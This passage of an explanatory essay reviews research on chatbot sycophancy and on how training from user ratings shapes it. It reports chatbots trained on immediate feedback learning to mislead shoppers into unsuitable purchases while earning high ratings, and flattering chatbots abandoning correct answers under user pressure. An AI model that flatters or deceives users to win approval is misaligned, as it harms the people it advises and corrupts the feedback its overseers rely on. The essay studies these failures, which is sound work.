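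Most people may also not click at all, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 1,000 people receive a candid reply and another 1,000 a flattering one. These numbers are invented:

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 500 |
| Satisfied users who click thumbs-up | 1%, or 7 | 4%, or 20 |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 500 |
| Dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down | 5%, or 15 | 1%, or 5 |
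| Share of clicks that are positive | 32% | 80% |

The candid reply satisfies more people, but the flattering one gets much better ratings, because delighted people click more often than contented ones, and annoyed people click more often than bored ones. Collecting more clicks wouldn't correct this bias. Developers can avoid it by measuring how much all users use each version, as OpenAI's A/B tests partly did. But people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so usage figures don't solve the problem of timing.

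### Asking again after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback works better when people give it after they learn the outcome. Chatbots advised shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Each chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them.

The researchers scored how well each shopper really did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

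To train the chatbots, Liang and colleagues used a larger language model to play the shoppers and compare pairs of conversations. In one version, the model gave feedback right after deciding what to buy. In the other, it first simulated the outcome, such as finding out whether the television had 8K resolution, and then gave feedback.

Training on immediate feedback led the chatbots to mislead shoppers. One small Llama model, trained with reinforcement learning, earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' real benefit averaged −0.71. Since the benefit of a purchase can't fall below −1, at least 71% of shoppers must have bought something that lacked what they needed. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the average benefit to 0.18.

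Liang and colleagues explain the difference by who predicts the outcome. Before the outcome is known, a shopper values a purchase at roughly

P(suitable) × 1 + P(unsuitable) × (−1)

where the probabilities are the shopper's own beliefs. If the chatbot convinces a shopper that a television is 90% likely to have 8K resolution, the purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the television doesn't have it, the purchase is really worth −1. Training on immediate feedback rewards the chatbot for pushing the 90% higher, which changes nothing about the television. In hindsight training the outcome comes from a simulator that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so exaggerating gains nothing. The simulator doesn't need to be very accurate either. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, the average benefit was still 0.12.

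The researchers then had 200 people shop with a somewhat newer model, half with a version trained on immediate feedback and half with a version trained on hindsight. Everyone rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
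|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differ by 0.05, about a third of the standard error, so they give no reason to prefer either chatbot. An A/B test that recorded only those ratings would have missed a large difference in how well the chatbots served people. OpenAI's tests may have had a similar limitation.

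This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a great deal, but the setting suits hindsight unusually well. The researchers told people what to look for, so nobody had to decide what they valued, and one fact determined whether the purchase succeeded. The purchases were also imaginary, so the regret was hypothetical too. All the training feedback came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained on people's own judgments in hindsight.

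Most advice takes longer to prove right or wrong. Liang and colleagues show that if an evaluator sees the first N steps of what follows, the part they haven't seen can change the comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (best reward − worst reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ (gamma) is how much each step counts compared with the one before. With γ at 0.9, ten steps leave up to 31% of the possible range unseen, and 50 steps leave only 0.5%. With γ at 0.99, 50 steps still leave 60%. So a short wait is enough for a television but perhaps not for advice about a marriage.

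### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have relied on feedback from real use for much longer than chatbot developers have. In 2023 Twitter chose which tweets to show by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In economists' terms, it treated engagement as a revealed preference.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see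 tweets like it.

Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted its political tweets less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its selections also made people feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general, but a bad guide for politics, where anger can hold people's attention without pleasing them.

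Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted. The top-ranked tweets were less angry and less partisan, mainly because the ranking left out tweets from the other side. They showed less hostility toward the user's own side but about as much toward the other side. The ranking had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with more tweets available might do better. Still, someone can sincerely want to see fewer opposing views, and a ranking based on what people say they want will reflect that.

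### Do people prefer flattery that serves them worse?

The evidence that people like flattering chatbots is strong, but it depends on what researchers compare them with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsement felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

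Cheng and colleagues conclude that the feature that does harm also attracts users. That seems right for the experiments with invented quarrels, because most people on an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong in those cases. But nobody knew who was right in the real quarrels, so some people who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The study also had no neutral chatbot, so the results could partly reflect a dislike of being told off.

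Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected from an even split. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who wanted objective advice more often chose the challenging one.

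In another of their experiments, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks or used none. Afterward, users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small and the measure exploratory, and users of the flattering chatbot spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, people blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with the flattering chatbot than after a neutral one. This suggests the disapproving chatbot may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different things.

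Making a chatbot more flattering than usual doesn't seem to make it more popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first gave the right final answer on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6% and the most flattering version on 8.7%. In separate conversations about topics such as a four-day week, people were less satisfied with the accurate version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5), but they rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. When 198 other people used the four versions to improve their emails, the results did not differ detectably in quality.

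These users weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers, since the questions that measured accuracy weren't part of their conversations. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the accurate version expressed it. If they disliked the tone, a developer could change that without making the chatbot less honest.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. The study gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was clearly biased, and 62% of its arguments supported whatever the person already favored. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they talked to it than if they decided alone, and they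 made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

A more flattering version, with 77% of its arguments on the user's side, lost most of this benefit. People found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the last result was borderline significant.

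Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. If an adviser always rates your plans two points too high, you can subtract two. This works only while the flattery stays at the level people are used to. On this account, the GPT-4o update was especially likely to mislead users because OpenAI suddenly raised the level without announcing it in advance, expecting only a subtle change.

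People also have to notice flattery before they can correct for it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices debug machine learning programs with a chatbot's help. Those with a highly sycophantic chatbot relied on it too much and did badly, and most users didn't notice the sycophancy.

These studies suggest that people mark a chatbot down for disagreeing with them but gain little from more flattery than they already get. Training on users' ratings will therefore probably push developers away from candor, though not necessarily toward ever more flattery. OpenAI's test users liked a more flattering model, but they may also have liked its other changes.

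### Which answer should count

Someone may say they want the truth, choose a chatbot that flatters them, and later regret taking its advice. A developer then has to decide whether the statement, the choice or the regret best reflects what that person values.

One argument for respecting the user's choice is that users know their own situation and have to live with the result. A developer who overrules the choice substitutes its own judgment for theirs. Choices can also track quality. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want the newer of two models again, and they also found it more useful. Someone who picks the chatbot that understands them best may want company that evening, which is a good reason. But this argument is weaker when people can't see what they are choosing, as with the novice programmers.

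The argument for trusting what people say they want is that they say it when they aren't tempted. A person who asks in advance for honest criticism may still dislike receiving it, and a developer who acts on that dislike helps them break their own resolution. Truthfulness was the most common request when Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed what people wanted from AI. However, asking for truth in a survey requires no sacrifice and is also the respectable answer. People may not know how much they will mind being contradicted until it happens.

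The later judgment benefits from information that the other two lack. The usual objection is that it rewards luck. Suppose better advice works out 90% of the time and worse advice 80%. If a developer compares one case of each, only the better advice succeeds 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2), and only the worse advice succeeds 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8). So when the outcomes differ, they favor the worse advice 31% of the time (8 out of 26). Luck here acts much like a labeler's random error, and with enough cases the better advice will come out ahead.

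Averaging users' ratings works less well when disasters are rare. If a piece of advice helps slightly 99 times in 100 and ruins the user once, there is a 61% chance that 50 users will all report being pleased. For advice like this, a judgment made beforehand by someone who understands the risk is better evidence than those 50 reports.

A more serious objection is that a chatbot can also influence the later judgment. Simulated outcomes prevent it from gaining by misrepresenting a television, but it could still change what the user counts as a good result. If a chatbot persuades someone that a friend was entirely to blame, that person may look back on the end of the friendship and give the advice five stars. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study couldn't change their standards this way because the researchers had set the requirement.

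This is also a problem for OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction. Throughout Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, users of the flattering chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood. They were also less satisfied with the people around them. The researchers learned this by asking about their social lives, and weekly ratings of the chatbot would not have revealed it.
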